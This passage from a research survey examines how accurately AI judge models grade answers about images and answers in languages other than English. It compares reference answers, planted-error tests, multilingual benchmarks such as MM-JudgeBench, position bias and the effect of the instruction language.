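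*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a stronger case of a reference doing harm, in a test without images. Judges looked for errors in news summaries, and the source article served the same purpose as the image does here. Seeing the article raised the judges' precision, the share of their complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. An article can have many correct summaries, just as a painting can have many correct descriptions, and a judge may treat harmless differences from the reference as errors.

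### Planted errors that strong judges miss

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four more recent judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 397B. They took good answers to questions about images and planted an error in each, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian or a statue that is not in the image. People checked every altered answer. The judges always saw the image.

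In pointwise grading without a reference, the judges gave the altered answer the same score as the original in 24.6% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. In pairwise grading, they failed to choose the original in 11.6% to 22.8% of cases. When they had both the image and a reference answer, they gave the altered answer a perfect score in 15.1% to 21.8% of cases. The reference was the original answer, so the two texts differed only in the planted error. With a reworded reference, the rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen.

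These figures do not show exactly how much the reference helped, because failure meant an unchanged score in some and a perfect score in others. Some planted faults were omissions or vaguer wording, which a judge might reasonably overlook.

The same study includes altered answers that human annotators thought deserved no penalty. Judges that had the image and a reference gave these answers a perfect score only 17.3% to 26.1% of the time, hardly more often than they did for answers with real errors. They appear to have marked down most answers that differed from the reference, whether or not the difference mattered. A low rate of missed errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge has checked the image.

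A reference can also be an image. In *SketchJudge* (2026), most models graded hand-drawn diagrams more accurately when they were also shown a correct diagram. The correct diagram helped less consistently with naming the type of error.

### When the image and the reference disagree

A judge that has both the image and a reference answer may find that they conflict. For example, the reference may say that the middle door is blue while the judge sees a green one. Either the judge has misread the photograph, as GPT-4o did with the doors in *KOFFVQA*, or the reference is wrong.

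The better choice depends on which kind of mistake is more common. Suppose that 2% of reference answers to yes-or-no questions about visible details are wrong, that the judge misreads 10% of the images, and that these mistakes are independent. In 1,000 questions, the judge alone would be wrong about 98 times and the reference alone about 18 times. The reference would then be right in 84% of the conflicts, and a judge that overruled it would do more harm than good. If the judge misread only 1% of the images, it would be wrong in about 10 conflicts and the reference in about 20, so trusting the image would be better. (These rates are invented.)

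A judge might misread 1% of photographs when checking for snow and 30% when counting the windows in a tower, so one rule for every conflict would not work well. The judge also cannot reliably tell when it has misread something. The safest instruction is probably to follow the reference on everything it covers, use the image only for claims the reference does not mention, and report any conflict so that a person can check it. With the first set of invented rates, a person would have to check 116 of 1,000 items to find 18 wrong references. Under this instruction, the judge could also mark down the snow answer for its false claim.

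Guo and colleagues use part of this rule. Their judge must treat the reference as true even when it disagrees with it. The judge sees no image or video, partly so that it does not re-judge what they show. They also tell it to ignore extra correct detail, but without the image it may also ignore false details.

No published experiment appears to have given judges an image alongside a reference that contradicts it. The closest is a text-only study by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, in which judges often disregarded the reference when it contradicted their own answer. When the researchers replaced the correct reference with the judge's own wrong answer, judges graded almost as accurately as with the original references. So they could follow a wrong reference, and failed mainly when it contradicted their own answer. An image that contradicts the reference might also lead a judge to disregard the reference.

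Models trained to reason before they reply may follow references more closely. On science questions with random replacement references, the standard version of Qwen3 30B lost 49.3 points of accuracy, while the reasoning version lost 13.8. But asking GPT-4o, a standard model, to reason step by step made it worse in the same study.

Other researchers have tested question-answering models on images that conflict with text. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) pairs pictures of coloured shapes with false captions, and *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) adds misleading text to a question about an image. These tests measure which source a model follows in its own answer. A judge also considers a candidate answer, which may agree with the image, the reference or neither.

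### Subjects and writing that the judge may not recognise

To check the name of a castle, the judge has to recognise the castle, which takes more than the ordinary vision needed to check for snow. GPT-5's low accuracy on *CUS-QA* suggests that even a strong judge often couldn't check such answers from the photograph. The judge might also make the same mistake as the system it is grading. If both mistake one Bohemian castle for another, the judge will accept an answer that names the wrong founder, and the photograph may make its verdict seem better supported than it is.

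Khan and colleagues included some errors of this kind, such as calling a kimono a sari or replacing the clay lamps of Diwali with candles. They fall under errors in meaning and context, one of the two categories that judges found hardest to detect in pointwise grading, but the results do not show how well judges detected the cultural errors alone. Kimonos are also well known outside Japan, so a judge that recognises one may still fail to recognise a Slovak dumpling dish or a Ukrainian singer.

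When an answer depends on writing in an image, the judge must also read that writing. Suppose the question, in Ukrainian, is which metro station a photograph shows, and the only clue is a sign reading "Університет" ("University"). The judge has to find the sign, read the Cyrillic letters and match them to a candidate answer that may be in Ukrainian or English. A judge that reads typed Ukrainian well in its prompt may still misread the same word in a photograph when it is small, tilted or partly hidden. With a reference answer, the judge would only have to compare two typed names.

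Developers can measure this limit before they use a judge by giving it the test questions and images without the reference answers, as Guo and colleagues did with Claude Opus 5, and comparing its answers with the references. Separate results for questions that depend on regional knowledge, on writing and on ordinary objects would show where the judge reads images too poorly to be used. Even if the judge does well, developers would also need to plant errors in correct answers in the same language and check whether the judge lowers their scores, because the judges in Cai and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers to easy questions that they could answer themselves.

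## How much accuracy image-seeing judges lose outside English

Outside English, an image-seeing judge can misunderstand the answer as well as misread the picture. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy by giving 22 judges more than 60,000 pairs of answers in 25 languages and having them choose the better answer in each pair. The judges saw the image but had no reference answer. GPT-5, the strongest judge, was right 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, the only low-resource language of the 25. Qwen3-VL-32B, the strongest open model, fell from 69.6% to 62.0%.

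### How the benchmark works

One half of their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, is a translation of *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the English benchmark that Zou and colleagues also used to measure image reliance. VL-RewardBench contains 1,250 pairs of answers, of which 749 test whether a judge notices false claims about an image, 318 require knowledge or maths, and 183 respond to general requests. People checked which answer in each pair was better. The other half of MM-JudgeBench contains questions about charts, with answers from two older models, Gemini 1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

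Gemini 3 Pro translated each question and its two answers into 24 languages in a single reply. Laskar and colleagues then used two automatic measures to rate how closely each translation matched the English. If a translation scored below 0.75, a person checked it by reading a version translated back into English. The researchers retranslated the bad ones and dropped any that still scored below 0.75.

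The judges received instructions in English to choose between answers based on correctness, completeness and detail, relevance and clarity, and the absence of unsupported claims, and to give a brief reason. Each judge graded every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two runs. A reply the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. Position bias is the difference in accuracy between the two orders, and length bias is the judge's tendency to prefer a longer answer that is wrong.

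Laskar and colleagues describe MM-JudgeBench as the first large benchmark for judges that combines images with many languages. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge under Multilingual, Multimodal and Multi-domain Constraints* introduces PolyVis, which also includes images and covers 12 languages. Results on PolyVis likewise show that a judge's performance depends on the combination of language and task.

### Accuracy by language

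The table shows accuracy on the translated VL-RewardBench pairs for nine of the judges. The middle column is an average calculated from the published results for each language.

| Judge | English | Average of 23 other languages | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.0% | 71.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.2% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
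| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6% | 69.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9% | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0% | 58.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.6% | 56.7% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

GPT-5 chose the wrong answer 18.3% of the time in English and 19.4% in Kazakh, a difference of 1.1 points, or about 14 pairs. It did no better in Russian than in Kazakh. For a developer using a judge this strong, the errors it makes in every language are a bigger concern than the language of the answers.

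Qwen3-VL-32B also lost little accuracy in most languages. Its average outside English and Kazakh was only half a point below its English score, although it dropped to between 66% and 67% in Bengali, Turkish and Hebrew. Its 7.6-point loss in Kazakh is more serious than it looks, because guessing would give 50%. The judge beat guessing by 19.6 points in English and 12.0 points in Kazakh, so it lost about two-fifths of its advantage. By the same calculation, InternVL-3.5-14B lost almost three-quarters of its advantage and GPT-5 lost less than 4%.

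Judges that are weaker in English do not always lose more accuracy in other languages. GPT-5 Nano was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, but it was as accurate in Kazakh as in English. In Laskar and colleagues' results, the two cheap models that did worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored only 40.2% and 54.6% in English, slightly below their own averages across all 25 languages. These results do not show, as the paper claims, that some cheaper models do well in English but collapse in other languages.

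### Judges that do no better than guessing

Seven of the 22 judges averaged 50% or less. They were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (40.8%), three sizes of Gemma 3 (34.9% to 45.0%), Pixtral 12B (41.7%), LLaVA-Critic-7B (49.5%) and the smallest InternVL model (50.0%).

These scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept a general or false-claim pair only if four small models all picked the wrong answer, so a judge with similar weaknesses will do worse than guessing on those pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored 19.1% on the false-claim pairs in English and 51.1% on the knowledge and maths pairs, which Li and colleagues chose differently.

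Laskar and colleagues also translated a second English benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), as training material. Translating its 5,211 expert-labelled pairs gave them more than 100,000 pairs. On the translated set, Gemma 3 27B averaged 61.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 60.5%, so neither is generally worse than guessing.

The choice of pairs may also have hidden some of the loss outside English. The four small models had failed on the English versions, and a similar judge that already fails in English has little accuracy left to lose in translation. On the second set, small open judges lost much more accuracy.

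| Judge | VL-RewardBench pairs, English → Kazakh | Multimodal RewardBench pairs, English → Kazakh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.6% → 76.6% | 71.3% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6% → 62.0% | 65.9% → 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9% → 58.5% | 63.2% → 52.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 53.8% → 52.6% | 64.3% → 49.5% |

InternVL-3.5-8B also scored only 49.7% in Greek on the second set, so a weak judge can fail even in a language with far more text available than Kazakh. Laskar and colleagues did not run GPT-5 on this set because of the cost, but GPT-5 Mini lost less than a point.

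LLaVA-Critic-7B was trained specifically to judge answers about images, but only 69.3% of its replies followed the requested format. If all the others were counted as wrong, it chose correctly in about 71% of its readable replies, and a scoring program that accepted other formats would have ranked it much higher. Formatting does not explain Gemma 3 12B's low accuracy of 42.0%, since it followed the format in 99.84% of its replies.

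### Accuracy by type of question

All the judges in the next table did worst on general requests. The figures are averages over the 25 languages.

| Judge | False claims about the image | Knowledge and maths | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 81.3% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 76.6% | 74.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.4% | 68.5% | 49.7% |
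| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.1% | 64.4% | 47.5% |

(Laskar and colleagues also give averages by task for all the judges, but these are identical to the figures for Qwen3-VL-32B and are probably a mistake.)

General requests make up 15% of the pairs but account for about 30% of GPT-5's errors. This may be because the better answer is less clear for these pairs than for a maths problem. When Li and colleagues had several people label the same 100 pairs from the whole benchmark, the average kappa was 0.70, so the labellers sometimes disagreed.

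However, debatable labels cannot be the whole explanation, because they are consistent enough for a judge to score much higher than 61%. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that IXC-2.5-Reward, a small model trained to score answers, reached 80.1% on the English general requests. The same model reached only 65.3% on false claims, so it may have learned what people like in an answer better than it learned to check images.

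The task on which judges lost the most accuracy outside English varied by model family. GPT-5 Mini and Nano lost an average of 3.5 points, or about six pairs, on general requests, but did slightly better outside English on the other two tasks. The InternVL judges lost the most on false claims (3.0 points), and the Qwen3-VL judges lost the most on knowledge and maths (2.0 points).

### When equal averages hide different verdicts

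In one published example, two answers describe a photograph of a dog beside a bench. One is correct, and the other invents an inscription on the bench, as in Zou and colleagues' park example. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected the answer with the invented inscription in English, but in French it chose that answer and praised it for being more detailed. Yet its average accuracy was slightly higher in French (41.7%) than in English (40.2%).

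GPT-5's averages in English and Kazakh are nearly equal, but its verdicts could also conflict like this on anywhere from about 1% to nearly 38% of pairs, depending on how much its errors in the two languages overlap. Fu and Liu measured cross-language consistency for text-only judges, but Laskar and colleagues do not report how often the verdicts matched.

*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tested 12 small models on matching captions to pairs of images that differed in one detail, such as an elephant in place of a giraffe. Native speakers had corrected the captions in 13 languages besides English. The models were not grading answers, but the results give some idea of how much accuracy judges lose outside English, because a judge also has to decide whether a text fits a picture.

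When the models chose between two images, their average accuracy was 64.8% in Greek and 64.6% in Vietnamese. The kappa between the two languages was 0.76, which implies that the results differed on roughly one example in ten. Azerbaijani, the language with the least text available, had a kappa of only 0.54 to 0.60 with each of the other languages.

Manea and colleagues also found a bias towards English, which MM-JudgeBench cannot detect because both answers in each of its pairs are in the same language. When one caption was in English and the other in Czech, the models wrongly chose the English one more often than the Czech one, by 13 mistakes per 100 examples. Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English and Qwen3-VL had almost none. A judge with this preference might favour a system that switches to English over one that correctly answers in Czech.

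Average accuracy also doesn't show position bias. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B were about equally accurate, at 61.9% and 62.2%, but their position biases were 36.4 and 2.5 points. The 4B model was therefore right about 80% of the time with the answers in one order and 44% in the other. All three open families that Laskar and colleagues compared had more position bias outside English, and for two of them it roughly doubled.

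| Judges | Position bias in English | Position bias in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 15.8 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

An unsure judge may rely on the order of the answers, which would explain why position bias increases outside English. A developer who grades each pair only once will be more exposed to that increase. Length bias differed much less between judges, ranging from 34 to 43 for the open models on the VL-RewardBench pairs.

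### What raised accuracy

Laskar and colleagues tested two judges both with and without asking for a reason. Dropping the request lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and by 4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Training helped more. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on their second set to name the better answer without giving a reason. On the VL-RewardBench pairs, the trained model was 14 points more accurate than the untrained model was without giving reasons, and 10 points more accurate than it was when giving them. That would put the trained model's accuracy at about 72%, above the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B and close to GPT-5 Nano.

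It is less clear that the variety of languages in the training set produced this gain. Li and colleagues report a similar gain of 14.7 points on the English benchmark for another small model trained to judge, so practice at judging may account for most of the improvement. Training a second copy on the English pairs alone would have separated the two effects, and results by language would have shown whether the gap in Kazakh narrowed.

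The evidence for multilingual training is more encouraging with text-only judges. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 72 languages, and these judges outperformed models up to nine times larger on multilingual tests. In 12 languages, including some absent from the training data, people also preferred the judges' reasons.

### What translated answers leave out

The quality of the translation can matter more than the language. When Laskar and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with weaker translators, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and to 58.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The 10.7-point drop with Flash-Lite is larger than the drop from English to Kazakh, so if Gemini 3 Pro translates less well into Kazakh than into French, part of the Kazakh loss comes from the translator.

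The translation checks do not settle this. An English speaker read about 200 answers translated back into English and found major errors in 0.5%, but back-translation can hide awkward wording. A native Bengali speaker found no major errors in 300 samples, but no Kazakh speaker did a similar check. GPT-5's score of 80.6% is the best evidence that the Kazakh answers kept their meaning, but a weaker judge may still struggle with clumsy Kazakh that GPT-5 understands.

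Another weakness of the benchmark's chart half is that GPT-5 supplied the labels. Three people checked 300 of them, and at least two agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B matched GPT-5's choice 70.9% of the time in English and 64.7% in Kazakh. English was the best language for 13 of the 15 open judges, and Kazakh was the worst for 10. This pattern fits the results on the other pairs, but a judge that shared GPT-5's mistakes would have scored higher because of them.

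Even a perfect translation of an English answer lacks the mistakes that a system makes when it writes in Kazakh, such as a wrong case ending, an invented word or a switch to Russian. The photographs and questions also come from English-language datasets, so a judge rarely needs to know a Slovak dish or a Czech castle. GPT-5's small loss therefore shows that it can read answers in other languages, but it may lose more accuracy on local subjects. Pairwise comparisons also cannot reveal the generous scores that Zhou and colleagues found in some languages.

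Some tests start from material in the language itself. *Kaleidoscope* (2025) collects 20,911 exam questions in 18 languages, 55% of which require an image, but it tests how well models answer questions, not how well they judge answers. *MM-Eval* tests judges in 18 languages, but only on text. Its problems are designed for multilingual use and include words that sound alike and answers that accidentally switch languages, according to *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026).

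Nobody appears to have published MM-JudgeBench results for flagship models newer than GPT-5. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), two newer judges, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, graded translations of images into several languages using criteria written for each image. Both ranked the four translation systems in the same order as human raters did, but scored every system slightly too high. This is weak evidence because it covers only four systems.

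### Answers that systems wrote in Japanese

The closest test with answers written in a language other than English measures safety instead of correctness. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), Noe, Suzuki and colleagues had five systems reply in Japanese to requests that are harmful only in combination with an image. One request pairs the text "I am going to print a million of these" with a picture of a banknote. Two native speakers rated 400 replies, and a third settled disagreements. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o then graded the replies, with and without the image and a Japanese reference answer.

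| What the judge received | Unsafe replies found, Gemini 3 Flash | Flagged replies that were unsafe, Gemini 3 Flash | Unsafe replies found, GPT-4o | Flagged replies that were unsafe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 45% | 24% | 37% |
| Image | 32% | 58% | 34% | 45% |
| Reference | 51% | 44% | 60% | 32% |
| Both | 48% | 56% | 70% | 30% |

This is a rare test that combines an image, a reference answer and a language other than English. The reference helped both judges find more unsafe replies. With both the image and the reference, Gemini found about as many unsafe replies as with the reference alone, and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-4o found the most unsafe replies when it had both, but 70% of the replies it flagged in that setup were safe. Only about 40 replies were unsafe, so a difference of 10 percentage points in the share found is about four replies.

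Even with a reference answer, the judges agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.55, compared with 0.68 between the two native speakers. Noe and colleagues did not test the judges on English replies, so these figures do not show how much accuracy the judges lost in Japanese.

In the study, GPT-4o wrongly flagged safe replies as curt as 「ダメ」 ("No") because they differed from the longer reference. The Japanese model LLM-JP-4-VL often replied this briefly in Japanese but much less often in English, so a benchmark that translated its English replies into Japanese would have contained few of the short ones that GPT-4o misjudged. Raters also found 46.2% of the model's English replies useful and safe, but only 5.0% of its Japanese ones. One of the researchers, working alone, rated the English replies, so this comparison is preliminary.

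## Whether instructions and reference should be in the language of the answer

A developer who wants a judge model to grade Czech answers has to choose a language for its instructions and for the reference answer. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický and colleagues used English instructions and references in the local language. Their judge agreed closely with native speakers, but that does not show whether another combination would have worked better.

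### Four ways to combine the languages

The table shows four options for the castle question.

| Set-up | Instructions | Reference answer | Candidate answer, as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | English | "Karel IV." | Czech |
| Everything in Czech | Czech | "Karel IV." | Czech |
| English reference | English | "Charles IV" | Czech |
| Translated answer | English | "Charles IV" | English |

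If the instructions are in English, the same prompt can be used for every language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) keeps its judge's prompt in English and everything else in the target language, so that the grades do not depend on how well someone translated the prompt. Models are also usually trained on far more instructions in English than in Czech.

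When the instructions and reference are in Czech, like the answer, the judge does not have to switch between languages, and the rubric can name the faults that Czech readers notice. But a Czech speaker has to check the prompt, and a developer working in 25 languages needs 25 such checks.

An English reference mainly saves money, because English references already exist for many questions and someone would have to write or translate the Czech ones. Translating the candidate answer lets the judge work entirely in the language it usually handles best, but the judge then grades the translation, which may contain new mistakes or lack some of the original ones.

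### Instructions for judges trained to grade

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) compared English instructions with instructions translated into Spanish and Basque. They trained small text-only judges, all versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on machine translations of a large English set of graded answers. In one setup, all the material was in Spanish or Basque. In the other, only the question and candidate answer were in those languages, and the instructions, scoring guide and reference answer stayed in English.

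The judges did better with English instructions, even if they had been trained with translated ones. When both training and testing used English instructions, the judges' scores correlated at 0.73 with the correct scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material.

GPT-4o wrote each answer to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and that score, rather than a human rating, counted as correct. The instructions, scoring guide and reference also changed language together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

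Even with English instructions, a judge may still need to know the answer language well. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, reached a correlation of 0.745 in Basque but only 0.266 in Spanish when it had English instructions and no training as a judge. After training on graded answers in all three languages, it reached 0.805 in Basque and 0.816 in Spanish.

### Instructions that help one judge and harm another

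Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) found in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that no instruction language was best for every judge. They tested nine prompting strategies on four open-weight text-only judges in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource, and collected more than a million scores. The judges graded translations, summaries, answers to questions and maths solutions on a scale of 1 to 5.

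Three of the nine strategies address the language of the answer. One keeps the instructions in English and tells the judge not to penalise a text for being in another language. Another translates the instructions and rubric into the answer language. The third tells the judge to translate the answer into English internally before grading it. The other six, which include reasoning step by step and acting as an expert, use English instructions.

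The table shows how much each judge's average score for the same texts changed when the researchers replaced plain English instructions with translated ones.

| Answer language | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
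| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Igbo | +0.02 | +0.48 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

About two-thirds of the texts in the study were human-written references, most of which presumably deserved high scores, so a fall of 2.16 points in Yoruba on a five-point scale is probably a serious error. Poor translation of the instructions may have caused it, because native speakers checked the prompts in only some of the languages. But they had checked the French, Spanish and Persian prompts, and Aya's scores still fell by 1.19 points in Persian and both Qwen judges' scores by more than half a point in French and Spanish.

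Gemma's gain may have less to do with language than it seems. With plain English instructions, Gemma gave answers to questions an average score of only 2.29, while the average across all judges and strategies was above 4.5. Under every other strategy, including those in English, its scores were close to the other judges'. The plain English prompt seems to have worked badly for Gemma, so almost any change might have helped. The translated prompts also differ from the plain English one in more than language. The published Catalan version describes the judge as an expert in evaluating translations, while the plain English one describes it as an evaluator.

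A higher average score does not show that a judge is more accurate. The better evidence comes from 12,565 human-rated machine translations involving 11 African languages. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings.

| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, judge acts as an expert | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
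| English, with a note about the answer language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Translated instructions | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Judge translates the answer first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Translated instructions gave Gemma its highest agreement with people and Aya its lowest. For the two Qwen judges, they led to slightly higher agreement than English instructions with a note, although they had lowered those judges' average scores. English instructions to act as an expert ranked first or second for all four judges. The study's only human ratings outside English are of translations, so these results may not apply to answers about facts.

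Mehrabi and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the judge, the strategy and the interaction between them, which is how much a strategy's effect depends on the judge.

| Share of variation in scores | All tasks | Translations | Summaries | Answers to questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% | 0.6% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Strategy | 1.2% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
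| Interaction | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

On every task, the interaction between judge and strategy was larger than the effect of strategy alone, so a prompt that works well with one judge may work badly with another. When the researchers ranked the strategies by average score, the rankings for different judges had a mean correlation of 0.46 on translations in high-resource languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones.

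### Instruction language and the stability of scores

In the six-language study *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters judged whether their own answers were correct, without a reference answer or image. The researchers changed the language of the instructions and left the question and answer unchanged.

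The language of the instructions made little difference on average. The researchers measured how often a model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, and the averages for the six instruction languages were within 2 percentage points of one another. But changing the language could reverse individual verdicts. A model's confidence in one correct French answer was 1.00 with English or French instructions and below 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones.

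*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how the instruction language affects a judge's use of different scoring scales. GPT-5 mini graded the same answers on 13 scales, some ordinary, such as 0 to 5, and some odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. It saw a reference answer if the dataset had one, but no images. The researchers converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100 and counted how many were more than 10 points away from the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 scale. The table gives the percentage of scores that were, averaged over the other 12 scales.

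| Answer language | Instruction language | Maths | Code | General requests | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% | 26.3% |
| English | Korean | 10.6% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| English | Chinese | 4.2% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 33.5% |
| English | Japanese | 2.1% | 15.3% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
| Korean | English | 1.8% | 13.0% | 9.3% | 29.9% |
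| Korean | Korean | 4.1% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 39.0% |

Scores for Korean answers were more stable with English instructions than with Korean ones on all four tasks. For English answers, however, Chinese and Japanese instructions gave more stable scores than English ones on maths.

The unusual scales account for much of the instability. Switching from English to Korean instructions raised the share of changed scores on general requests from 28.8% to 53.8% on the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, but lowered it from 6.2% to 5.6% on the scale from 0 to 10.

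Judges seem to favour familiar numbers even on unusual scales. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5 mini most often gave 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. Telling it to give 7.2 to a fully correct answer reduced the share of changed scores on maths from 64.8% to 3.2%. A developer can avoid most of this problem by using an ordinary scale and saying what the highest score means.

Kim and colleagues did not compare the Korean, Chinese or Japanese results with human ratings, so the more stable scores may not have been more accurate.

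### Translating the answer before grading

In Mehrabi and colleagues' test, telling the judge to translate the answer internally gave the lowest agreement with people for three of the four judges and the second-lowest for the fourth, Aya. But on translations and summaries, average scores varied less between languages with this prompt than with either English instructions plus a note or translated instructions.

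A separate translation program might do better than a judge that translates and grades in one reply, but Mehrabi and colleagues did not test this. The translator's quality would matter a great deal. In Laskar and colleagues' study, using a weak translator to prepare the answers lowered a judge's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

Translation can also remove what the judge is supposed to grade. *ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, includes three expert-rated answers to a question about the phrase "lágrimas de crocodilo" ("crocodile tears"). Two explain the phrase correctly, but one scores 5 and the other scores 4 because its example sentence uses Brazilian forms, such as "carteira de motorista" for a driving licence instead of "carta de condução". An English translation would probably render both terms as "driving licence", leaving the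 judge no reason to score the two answers differently. This matters if the rubric includes fluency, but not if the judge grades only correctness.

Another danger is that the translator corrects mistakes. For *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini translate 419 English questions, each with two answers, into Chinese and told it to keep every error. Yin also made a version that mixed Chinese and English, as people often do when writing about technical subjects. Four text-only judges chose the better answer in each pair without a reference. In the table, a tie counts as half right.

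| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in mixed language | Verdicts changed, English to Chinese | Verdicts changed, English to mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

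If ties count as wrong, the published figures imply that when the text was in Chinese, GPT-4.1 mini went from right to wrong on about 10 pairs in 100 and from wrong to right on about 4.

Even without translation, swapping the order of the two answers changed an average of 12.1% of these judges' verdicts in English, about as many as translating the text into Chinese did. Yin did not test how many verdicts would change if the English text were only reworded. Swapping the order changed more verdicts in Chinese (14.9%) and the most in mixed language (18.1%), so developers who grade mixed-language answers have more reason to test both orders.

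Every judge was more accurate in English, but this doesn't show that translating Chinese answers into English would help. The English texts were the originals and the Chinese ones were machine translations, so translation errors may explain some of the lost accuracy. After 19 items flagged by an automatic check were removed, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed, but no bilingual person checked the remaining items. Testing whether translation into English helps would require answers originally written in Chinese.

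Yin also compared the better answer from each pair with its own Chinese translation, which should produce a tie. The judges called a tie in 82.3% to 97.5% of cases. Otherwise, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku chose Chinese in 15.0% of cases and English in 2.6%. These judges showed no general preference for English, unlike the small models that Manea and colleagues tested on captions in English and Czech. A judge without that preference can still be less accurate in Chinese.

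### An English reference for an answer in another language

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether a judge can compare an answer in one language with a reference in another. They trained Hercule, a set of text-only judges built on Llama 3.1 8B, one each for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. The question and candidate answer were in the target language, while the instructions, criteria, reference answer and Hercule's feedback were in English.

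On a test set of 500 questions, the weighted kappa between Hercule's scores and the intended ones averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.69 in Telugu to 0.75 in German and French. Weighted kappa treats a one-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a four-point difference. GPT-4o reached 0.64 with the same English criteria and references but no special training. GPT-4o had also written the test answers to deserve particular scores, as in the Basque study, which used a translated version of the same test. This may have made the answers easier to tell apart than real ones.

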